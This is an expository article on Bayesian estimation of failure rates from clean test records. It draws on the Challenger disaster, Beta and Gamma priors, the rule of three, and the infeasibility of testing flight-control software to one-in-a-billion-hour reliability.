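# Bayesian Updating from Test Results: Failure Rates, Priors and the Limits of Passive Testing

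## How a test result changes belief about a failure rate

Bayesian updating is a way to revise a probability given new evidence, using a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century. People who judge the safety of a machine, a drug or a piece of software use it to estimate how likely the thing is to fail next time, given how many times it has run and how many times it has failed. The unknown failure rate is the probability that one trial ends in the kind of failure the tester is counting. A trial may be a flight, a patient, an hour of operation, a mile of driving or a prompt to a language model. The prior is the set of probabilities that someone gives to the possible failure rates before seeing the test result, and the posterior is the set of probabilities after taking the result into account.

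Clean results, in which the tester observed no failure, are the hard ones to interpret. A clean result does not mean that the failure rate is zero, because a system that fails once in a thousand trials will pass a test of a hundred trials about nine times in ten. How far a clean result should lower the estimate depends on the length of the test, the rates that seemed possible beforehand, and how the tester picked the trials. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to passive testing, in which the tester fixes the inputs in advance and runs them all regardless of earlier results.

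### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The previous 24 Shuttle flights had all returned. The physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the 1986 report of the presidential commission on the accident. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

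Suppose for the moment that one of these two figures is correct. Bayes' rule then takes its simplest shape, the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. "Unsafe" means the engineers' failure rate of 1 in 100, and "safe" means the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000. The probability that a hypothesis H is true and the evidence e occurs equals P(H) × P(e given H), and it also equals P(e) × P(H given e), so the two products are equal. When we divide this equation for "unsafe" by the same equation for "safe", P(e) cancels, which shows that the odds of "unsafe" against "safe" after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

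*High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, a tutorial from the online mathematics encyclopedia Arbital, gives a medical example. A fifth of the patients have a disease, and a test strip turns black for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds after a black strip are 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If the strip turned black for 45% of the sick and 15% of the healthy, the probability would still be 43%, because it depends only on the prior odds and the likelihood ratio.

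At the engineers' rate, each Shuttle flight had a 0.99 chance of returning safely, so the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 0.786. At the managers' rate, it was 0.9998. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.79, so the Shuttle's 24 safe flights were hardly any evidence against the engineers' rate. A single loss is much stronger evidence, because its probability was 0.01 at the engineers' rate and 0.00001 at the managers', a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in the engineers' favour.

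An observer who trusted the managers before the first launch might put the odds that the engineers were right at 1 to 99. After 24 safe flights, the odds fall to about 1 to 126. The loss of Challenger multiplies them by 1,000, to about 8 to 1 in the engineers' favor, a probability of 89%. The order of the flights does not affect the result, because multiplication does not depend on order.

Adding is often easier than multiplying, so we can take the base-2 logarithm of each ratio. The size of that logarithm is the evidence in bits, and one bit doubles or halves the odds. The observer began with 6.6 bits against the engineers. The 24 safe flights added 0.35 bits against them and the loss added 10 bits in their favor, which leaves 3 bits, or odds of 8 to 1, in their favor. Each safe Shuttle flight contributed about 0.0145 bits, so it would have taken 688 of them to cancel one loss. Kaur (2026),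 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same unit to weigh clean results on safety benchmarks for language models.

Officials at NASA's Flight Readiness Reviews gave safe flights much more weight than this. Feynman found that they often accepted a known risk because earlier flights had run the same risk and survived. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. A harmless first shot has a likelihood ratio of 5/6, or 0.83, between a six-chambered revolver with one round in it and an empty one. The 24 flights were only slightly stronger evidence of safety than that shot.

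The count of safe returns also leaves out damage found after several flights, when hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, or had eroded the rings. Officials cited a safety factor of three, because a ring in an experiment had failed only when the erosion was three times as deep. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign of something nobody understood. In Bayesian terms, they disagreed about which observation to put into the likelihood ratio. Anyone who thought the erosion even 1.3 times as probable on a vehicle with a 1-in-100 failure rate as on one with a 1-in-100,000 rate had enough evidence in that one observation to cancel the evidence from all 24 safe returns.

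A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses it includes. The 1,000 to 1 ratio from the loss favours the engineers' figure over the managers', but it does not establish that the rate was 1 in 100. The whole record, 24 safe flights and then a loss, is about 1.9 times as probable at a rate of 1 in 25 as at 1 in 100. Whether to take 1 in 25 seriously depends on the prior.

### Priors from a reference class

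The odds of 1 to 99 were an assumption. One way to improve on it is to start from the failure frequency in a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. NASA had such a class for the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had reviewed earlier rocket flights to estimate the reliability of solid-fuel rockets. He found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, which Feynman gives as 1 in 25.

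That figure includes the first few flights of new rockets, when engineers are still finding and fixing design errors. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought a rate below 1 in 100 might be possible with special care over parts and inspection, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the day. Each Shuttle carried two boosters, so he doubled the rate for a single rocket to get the rate for a flight. The prior estimate of a booster failure therefore ranges from 8% a flight down to 2% or a little less, depending on which rockets one considers comparable. Only the 1 in 25 comes from a count of past flights, and the lower rates are judgments about how much better a mature or carefully inspected rocket should do.

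The 24 safe flights are more informative about these candidates than about the dispute between engineers and managers. The probability of 24 safe flights is 14% if the failure rate is 8% a flight, and 62% if it is 2%. The likelihood ratio is 0.22, which is more than two bits of evidence against the 8% rate from the class that includes every early flight. A prior from a broad class can therefore be too pessimistic, and a modest amount of direct experience will correct it if the rate it implies is high enough for failures to show up.

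NASA officials argued that Ullian's figures did not apply because they came from unmanned rockets, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also found the officials inconsistent, because they declined to estimate reliability from history but then appealed to the historically high success of manned flight. Their objection is partly sound, since crewed vehicles get more inspection and the record of unmanned rockets may well overstate their failure rate. But going from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000 means dividing the rate by 2,000, and the officials offered no evidence for an adjustment of that size.

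The estimated failure rate depends on the choice of reference class, even within the record of a single machine. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, and a mission used about 500 seconds. That is one serious failure per engine in every 31 missions. But 13 of the 16 failures fell in the first half of the record, and the second half alone gives one in 83. Feynman accepted that engineers had probably solved many of the early problems. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or 1 in 500 per engine per mission, and added that the known, unsolved problems would increase the risk further. The manufacturer's engineers put the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at the Marshall center at 1 in 300, an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000.

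### The failure rate as a continuous unknown

With this many estimates, comparing only two is too crude. The full calculation lets the failure rate p take any value between 0 and 1 and represents the prior as a curve over that range. It assumes that the trials are independent and share the same p, so someone who knew p would learn nothing about the next trial from the outcome of the last. The Shuttle fit this assumption poorly because engineers kept changing the engines and the erosion varied from joint to joint. When the assumption holds, a particular sequence of n trials with r failures has probability p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r).

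The prior is usually a Beta distribution, which comes from a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b, both above zero. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Statisticians like it because multiplying the prior by the probability of the data only adds the exponents, so a Beta(a, b) prior and r failures in n trials give a Beta(a + r, b + n − r) posterior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret a Beta(a, b) prior as equivalent to having already seen a + b imaginary trials, a of which failed. The posterior mean is then (a + r)/(a + b + n), which is total failures divided by total trials, counting both real and imaginary ones.

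The posterior mean is also the predictive probability, the chance that the next trial fails, because that chance is the average of p over the posterior. The oldest instance is Laplace's treatment of the sunrise, which Costa (2025) works through in *From Hume to Jaynes*, a study of the problem of induction. If every value of p is equally likely at the start, which is a Beta(1, 1) prior, then after n sunrises without exception the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the probability that the sun fails to rise is 1/(n + 2).

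The number of failures in a longer run of future trials follows the beta-binomial distribution, which averages binomial distributions over the posterior for p. It is wider than a binomial distribution with the same mean, because trials that share an unknown failure rate tend to succeed or fail together. Under a Beta(1, b) posterior, the probability that the next m trials all succeed is b/(b + m). After 300 clean trials from a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 301), and the probability that the next 300 are also clean is 301/601, just over one half.

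### The rule of three

Many practitioners skip the prior and report an upper limit. The best-known rule for this comes from "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1983). If none of n patients had the event, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues brought the rule to surgeons' attention in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). The exact limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no events in n trials is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n once n passes 30 or so. For 300 trials, the exact limit is 0.994% and the rule gives 1%.

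Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major vascular injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. The highest rate of such injuries still compatible with the data ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They called it premature, even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single series like these.

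A 95% confidence limit comes from a procedure that, over many uses, sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty. Saying that this particular rate has a 95% probability of lying below the limit requires a prior. With a uniform prior, the confidence limit and the 95% probability limit after n trials without a failure nearly coincide, at about 3/(n + 1). The confidence limit can also be interpreted using likelihood ratios. In one of two letters about an article by Winkler and his co-authors, published as *Comments by Browne and Eddings and Reply* (2002), Eddings proposed reporting every rate whose likelihood is at least some fraction of the best-fitting rate's, without using a prior. The 95% limit corresponds to a fraction of one twentieth, so n trials without a failure provide about 4.3 bits of evidence against a failure rate of 3/n when the alternative is a system that never fails.

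Browne objected that 3/n is too high in small samples, by 7.8% at n = 20 and by a fifth or more below n = 9. He printed the exact formula with 0.95 in place of 0.05, an error the reply pointed out. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a problem that matters more in practice, which is that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose two components each pass 300 trials without a failure, so each has a limit of 1%. Adding the limits gives 2% for the pair, but if both rates were 1%, the chance of two clean runs would be one in 400, not the one in 20 used to set a 95% limit.

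### Choosing a prior when there are no failures

Suppose a system has gone through 300 trials without a failure, and three analysts started from different priors. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. Beta(½, ½), named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is U-shaped, with its highest density near 0 and 1. Beta(1, 999) has a mean of 1 in 1,000 and carries the weight of 1,000 imaginary trials. Winkler and colleagues used it in a medical case after consulting experts. The last column of the table shows the results if the system had instead failed once in the 300 trials.

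| Prior | Prior mean | Mean after 0 in 300 | 95% of the posterior lies below | Mean after 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% | 0.99% | 0.66% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 0.17% | 0.64% | 0.50% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.15% |

The analysts' estimates after the clean run differ by a factor of four. More testing will remove part of this disagreement. After 30,000 clean trials, the 1,000 imaginary trials in Beta(1, 999) have little effect, and the posterior mean is within about 3% of the one from the uniform prior. But the gap between Beta(1, 1) and Beta(½, ½) will remain until failures occur. With no failures, the posterior mean is close to a/n, so the analyst who started with a = ½ will keep reporting about half the failure rate of the analyst who started with a = 1. After ten failures, their estimates are within 5% of each other.

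The number a also determines how much the first failure raises the estimated failure rate. Observing one failure instead of none multiplies the posterior mean by (a + 1)/a, which is 2 when a is 1 and 3 when a is ½. An analyst who uses a very small a is therefore very reassured by a clean record, but must raise the estimate by a correspondingly large factor after the first failure.

Uniform and Jeffreys priors are both called "noninformative" because their users intend them to have no material effect on the result. Winkler and colleagues showed that this label is wrong when no failures are observed. They applied the symmetric priors Beta(a, a), with a between 0 and 1, to 167 trials without a failure. The upper 95% point of the posterior ranged from 1.8% down to arbitrarily close to zero. With only ten trials, the top of that range rose to 24% and the bottom did not change. In the limiting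 case Beta(0, 0), which some statisticians also recommend, a record without failures gives no proper posterior distribution. Because they are symmetric, these priors also imply an even chance that the system fails more often than not, which hardly anyone believes of a new drug or an aircraft.

Winkler and colleagues advise stating what one actually knows. They found it fairly easy to elicit a prior mean, the probability that any given trial fails, and a high percentile, and then to fit a Beta distribution to the two. Their example is a contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make tissue show up on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). A new one has been given to 167 patients without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, which is little help to a doctor choosing between them. Winkler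 and colleagues set the prior mean at the old agent's rate, assumed a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%, and obtained Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients, the posterior mean is 0.022%.

The estimate falls to a seventh of its starting value after 167 patients, a surprisingly large drop given that the old agent would probably have caused no reaction among them either. The drop is so large because a is tiny. A Beta distribution with a = 0.042 has about two thirds of its probability below a rate of one in a million. Neither of the two assessed numbers expresses such an optimistic opinion, and a radiologist might well reject it on seeing it. One reaction among the 167 patients would have put the estimate at 0.53%, almost 25 times as high. A mean and a percentile do not determine a prior, and assessors of self-driving cars face the same problem when they can state only part of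 their beliefs. The conclusion is firmer for the upper limit than for the mean. Winkler and colleagues kept the prior mean at 0.15%, varied the weight of the prior from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients, and never found an upper 95% point above 0.4%.

Not everyone has the knowledge for an informative prior, or an audience that will accept one. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen examined the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). In a follow-up, *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), they favored the uniform (Bayes-Laplace) prior among the noninformative ones. For safety work, this is the more cautious of the two priors in the table because it gives the higher failure rate after a clean run. It also agrees closely with the rule of three. Winkler, in his reply to Eddings, asked authors to publish the likelihood, commit to a prior, and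 show how the posterior and the decision would change under other reasonable priors. This seems the right standard, and the table above illustrates why a single posterior is not enough.

Some priors go further and give some probability to perfection. Costa recounts that Jeffreys disliked the uniform prior because, under it, no number of sunrises gives any probability to the claim that the sun will always rise. He therefore gave half of the prior to the single point of no exceptions and spread the other half evenly. After n successes, the likelihood ratio in favour of perfection is n + 1. For a system with 300 clean trials, this prior gives a 99.7% probability that the system never fails. The chance that the next trial fails is about 1 in 91,000, compared with 1 in 302 under the uniform prior alone. Costa objects that nothing in the data can justify how much prior probability is given to perfection.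 The objection is decisive for engineered systems, because nearly all of the reassurance comes from the analyst's prior belief that the system is flawless.

Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which using an upper limit was not a safe way to resolve these difficulties. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. About 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder, and the test detects it with probability 0.999. The probability that she was ill also depended on the false alarm rate, which is the probability that a healthy baby tests positive. The only data on this rate were the 13,000 trials without a false alarm. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the rate, and putting that limit into Bayes' rule gives a probability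 just below 2% that she was ill. The Beta(1, 999) prior gives a posterior mean of 1 in 14,000 for the false alarm rate, and a probability of 5.3% that she was ill.

The "conservative" figure thus understated the danger to the child by a factor of three, because a high false alarm rate makes a positive result weaker evidence. Winkler and colleagues conclude more generally that inputs should be candid estimates and that caution should be applied when making the decision. A failure rate used in a further calculation should be entered as a whole distribution, or as the mean of that distribution if the calculation needs the probability of a single event.

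### Why an expected result moves belief only a little

Before a test, the expected posterior equals the prior. The expected posterior is the average of the posteriors that the possible results would produce, weighted by the probability of each result. The proof needs only the law of marginal probability. In the general form Arbital gives, the probability of H is the sum, over all possible results e, of the probability that H and e are both true. Each term in the sum equals P(e) × P(H given e), so the sum is the expected posterior.

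The Shuttle observer who gave the engineers a 1% chance of being right can check this for the first flight. The probability of a loss on that flight, averaged over the two views, is about 0.011%. A loss would raise the 1% to 91%, and a safe return would lower it to 0.990%. These changes balance when each is multiplied by the probability of the result that causes it. In general, if a result has probability q, the change in belief it would cause, times q, is equal in size and opposite in direction to the change its absence would cause, times 1 − q. A result that someone expects with 95% probability can therefore shift any of their beliefs by at most about five percentage points.

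A person therefore cannot count both outcomes of a test as evidence for the same conclusion. Arbital gives an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, told a congressional hearing that the absence of any sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Sabotage would certainly have raised his estimate of the probability of a conspiracy, so its absence should have lowered it, if only slightly, because sabotage is less likely without a conspiracy than with one. Likewise, if a failure would count against a system, a clean result must count at least slightly in its favour.

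The balance also provides a check on whether a prior reflects what the analyst believes. Under Beta(1, 999), a run of 300 trials without a failure has a probability of 77%, so it is unsurprising and lowers the estimated failure rate only from 0.1% to 0.08%. The same run has a probability of 1 in 301 under the uniform prior and about 1 in 31 under Beta(½, ½). An analyst who used the uniform prior and was not astonished by the run did not really believe that prior. The fall in the estimate from 50% to 0.33% under the uniform prior mostly corrects a pessimism that nobody held, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the test.

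The limit of five percentage points applies to probabilities, not odds. Suppose an engineer gives a 1% chance to a wiring fault that would make every trial fail. One successful trial, which the engineer expected with a probability of about 99%, rules the fault out. The engineer's belief moves by only one percentage point, but the likelihood ratio is zero and the evidence against the fault, measured in bits, is infinite.

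## Flight-control software and the one-in-a-billion requirement

One successful trial rules out a fault that would show up every time, but it is almost no evidence against a fault that shows up once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Civil aviation sets its strictest requirement at that rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any failure condition likely to destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, defines this as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

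The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the accident record of the 1970s. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were then about four accidents per million hours of operation, and about a tenth of them involved aircraft systems. The new objective for all systems together was one accident in 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness divides this by 100, assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, which gives one in a billion hours for each condition.

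The one-in-a-billion requirement is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even if a system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

For hardware, engineers can often support a figure like this by calculation, because they know how fast parts wear out and can install spares that fail more or less independently. Software, which does not wear out, fails when its inputs trigger a design fault that has been there from the start. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the edition in force when Littlewood and Strigini wrote, left software out of the numerical assessment on the grounds that nobody could feasibly assess how many errors remained after testing. Manufacturers instead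 followed a development process set out in an industry document, DO-178. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounted to requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting other, insufficient evidence for it.

### How long a sufficient test would take

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a manufacturer would have to test its software. A program's faults are fixed, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures look random. If each input causes a failure with probability p and the program receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−pKt). A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second. Even at ten, p must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the failure probability of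 a ten-hour flight below 10⁻⁹.

That target corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli give the expected wait for the first failure when several copies run at once:

| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is ten times less strict, so each test takes a tenth as long. Testing ten copies would still take over 11,000 years, and Butler and Finelli thought ten was about the most a manufacturer could usually afford.

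A single failure is also too little evidence to judge the software by. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of rejecting software that meets the target and a 1% risk of passing software that fails ten times as often. The test then has to run until the third failure, which is expected to take 342 years with 10,000 copies. A tester who stopped as soon as the verdict was certain could pass the software after about 93 years. Waiting for a failure-free result is no quicker, since by the rule of three it takes three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

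Testing faster than real time helps only when the system is idle for most of its time in service. If it receives one input a day and the tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's ten-hour target takes 1.3 years to test. Flight-control software receives inputs about as fast as a computer can process them, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

Testers normally repair the faults they find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement in a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes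 longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

### An even bet on an equally long future

Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume a constant failure rate of λ per hour, so the probability of surviving any t hours is e^(−λt), and the likelihood of the failure-free run is e^(−λt₀). This is the continuous version of (1 − p)ⁿ, the likelihood for n separate trials without a failure.

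For an observer who knows nothing about λ, they use a flat prior, which gives every positive rate the same density. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which here is just e^(−λt₀). The area under that curve from zero to infinity is 1/t₀, so multiplying by t₀ makes it a proper probability density:

posterior density of λ = t₀ × e^(−λt₀)

The chance of surviving a further t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over this posterior:

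∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ ∫ e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program with a clean record has an even chance of running for as long again without failure. Similarly, 300 clean trials from a uniform prior gave a little over one half for the next 300. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free observation first. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of a failure in the next hour is 1 in 1,001, about a million times the required limit.

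Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is unrealistic, since hardly anyone thinks a rate of a thousand failures an hour is as plausible as one a year. They use it because the more usual choice, a prior equivalent to almost no imaginary data, doesn't give a usable posterior when testing has produced no failures. Beta(0, 0) has the same problem for separate trials.

### How strong the prior must be

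An observer with real beliefs about λ can express them as a Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ). It plays the part that the Beta distribution plays for separate trials, and one can think of it as a imaginary failures in b imaginary hours. A clean run of t₀ hours changes b to b + t₀ and leaves a alone. Averaging e^(−λt) over the new distribution gives the chance of surviving a further t hours:

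((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

With a = 1 and b = 0, this reduces to the earlier result.

Littlewood and Strigini apply the formula to a much easier requirement, an even chance of lasting a million hours, and suppose that the tester has seen 1,000 hours without failure. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 meets this requirement after the test, but the program's chance of lasting a million hours is 45.8% under that prior before any testing, and the test adds 4.2 percentage points. A prior with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333 also meets it, and there the chance is 49.9% before testing. They conclude that a tester who believes in a million-hour system after so short a test must have believed in it at the start.

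That claim is slightly too strong. A prior with a = 0.1003 and b = 1 gives the program only a 25% chance of lasting a million hours, and the same test raises it to 50%. This prior puts almost half of its probability on rates above one failure in 1,000 hours, and a run without failures makes most of those rates implausible. So a short test can help rule out software that is plainly bad. It cannot distinguish a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours from one in a million, because the software would very probably pass at either rate.

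When the requirement is one failure in a billion hours, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. A 10,000-hour run without failure has a probability of 0.990 for a program that fails once in a million hours and 0.99999 for one that fails once in a billion. The likelihood ratio of 0.99 provides about 0.014 bits of evidence, roughly what a single safe Shuttle flight contributed to the dispute between NASA's engineers and managers. An observer with a = 1 who wants an expected failure rate of 10⁻⁹ after those 10,000 hours needs a prior equivalent to 999,990,000 imaginary hours of testing. A smaller a would require fewer imaginary hours, but only by assuming from the outset that the software is almost perfect.

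### Development methods and earlier products

A strong prior belief is legitimate if evidence supports it. One possible source of evidence is the track record of the development method. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product developed with a method as a trial, which succeeds if the product meets the requirement. With a uniform prior on the method's success rate, the sunrise formula applies, so after ten successes in ten trials, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the requirement.

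Because of that remaining chance, if a product that misses the requirement fails once in a million hours, ten earlier successes leave an expected failure rate at least 83 times the permitted one. It would take 998 successes to bring the contribution from that chance down to 10⁻⁹, and confirming each success would take something like a billion hours of operation. The products would also have to be similar. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire control system, and note that nobody has a measure of similarity that would answer the question. In the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), an expert committee judged that better methods can produce better software, but that the correlation between the two is too weak to serve as evidence of dependability.

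The operating record of an earlier version of the same product is more relevant. Manufacturers of mechanical equipment often build trust this way, by improving one weak part at a time and leaving each version in service long enough to collect statistics. With software, a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. A change in operating conditions can also make the record irrelevant. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable, but it failed catastrophically when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where its assumptions about operating conditions no longer held. An earlier version's record would justify a strong prior if it were very long and came from the same conditions of use, and if the design were simple enough for engineers to show that the change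 could not affect the rest of the system.

### Independently written versions

Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. With three versions, the system fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. Butler and Finelli take p as one in a million per execution, with one execution a second. The probability that the system fails in an hour is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, compared with about 3.6 × 10⁻³ for a single version.

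The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli put the failure probability for the hour at anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. They also show why testing cannot establish whether the assumption holds. The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so the joint failure rate of each pair can be no higher than the rate required of the whole system, and measuring it takes as long as testing the system directly. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a test of 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

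In experiments on less reliable programs, separately written versions have not failed independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

This can happen even if the teams did not copy one another. Littlewood and Strigini attribute it to some inputs being harder than others. Let q be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. The probability that a single version fails is the average of q over all inputs, and the probability that two versions fail together is the average of q². The average of q² exceeds the square of the average by the variance of q, so the versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard. If one input in 1,000 makes half of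 all versions fail and the rest cause no failures, two versions fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Voting still improves reliability somewhat. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Les Hatton's analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, in which three voting versions failed five to nine times less often than one. That justifies a somewhat stronger prior for software of ordinary reliability. A stronger claim would require evidence that joint failures stay rare at much lower failure rates, and Butler and Finelli saw no way to get that evidence from experiments.

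### Formal proof

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program satisfies its specification. It covers every input, so it avoids the problem of sampling. Littlewood and Strigini see two weaknesses. The proof may contain an error, in which case the true failure rate could be anything. It also applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

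*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after twenty years, adds that proof and careful development are evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. They give an analyst a reason to reserve some prior probability for a fault-free program, which a clean record alone does not. How much to reserve depends on how often proofs turn out to be wrong. If a program with a fault would fail once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a fault must be no more than 1 in 100,000 for the expected failure rate to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour. Judging that chance requires a count of proved properties that later turned out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting it.

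Daniels and Tudor are more optimistic because automated proof has become much more practical since 1993. They describe a trial at the University of Warwick in which assessors looked for 48 errors planted in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions. Human reviewers and two automated tools each found all 48. The tool based on formal methods, which Tudor's company makes, also found an unplanted error and worked 60 to 80% faster. The trial is good evidence about speed, but a method that misses 6% of errors could still find all 48, and that rate is far from 1 in 100,000.

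Several kinds of evidence together are better than one. A Bayesian can form the prior from the development method's track record and then update it on the test results. Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest, because each kind of evidence is weak at such low failure rates.

### The constant failure rate

All of these calculations assume that a program is equally likely to fail at any time. Daniels and Tudor call this a misuse of statistics, because most programs store information between one execution and the next. In their example, a program fails when a counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. A tester could run the program 65,535 times without trouble and see it fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February could also run for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fail the following day. The formula t₀/(t₀ + t) would have given it a 99.93%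 chance of surviving that day.

A million copies running for an hour are also not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, because neither the counter failure nor the leap-day failure would show up in most one-hour runs. Butler and Finelli's table relies on that equivalence.

These examples undermine the case for approving software on the strength of its past service, which Daniels and Tudor say parts of the industry are lobbying to do. They weaken the 1993 argument much less. Butler and Finelli had already noted that a failure probability that varies over time would require even more testing, because the tester would have to start the program from many different internal states. A tester who chose dates at random would pick 29 February about once in 1,461 trials, and the statistical model would work again for that fault, but the tester would have to know beforehand that the date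 mattered. The simple model therefore overstates how much a clean record shows about reliability, and it still requires a billion hours of testing.

### The service record

Daniels and Tudor report, however, that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. They argue from this record that the standard is sufficient and that the situation is better than Littlewood and Strigini described.

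The service record is substantial. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when Daniels and Tudor wrote. At around 3,300 hours a year each, roughly the usage implied by Littlewood and Strigini's fleet example, they would accumulate a billion hours in 11 years. Airline service has in effect been the test that no manufacturer could run. But those hours are spread over many different programs, and the program in a new aircraft starts with none of its own. The record is evidence about that program only through the argument from development methods, with all its difficulties about similarity. Daniels and Tudor's position is also awkward, because they warn against trusting a product's service history but rely on service history to defend the standard.

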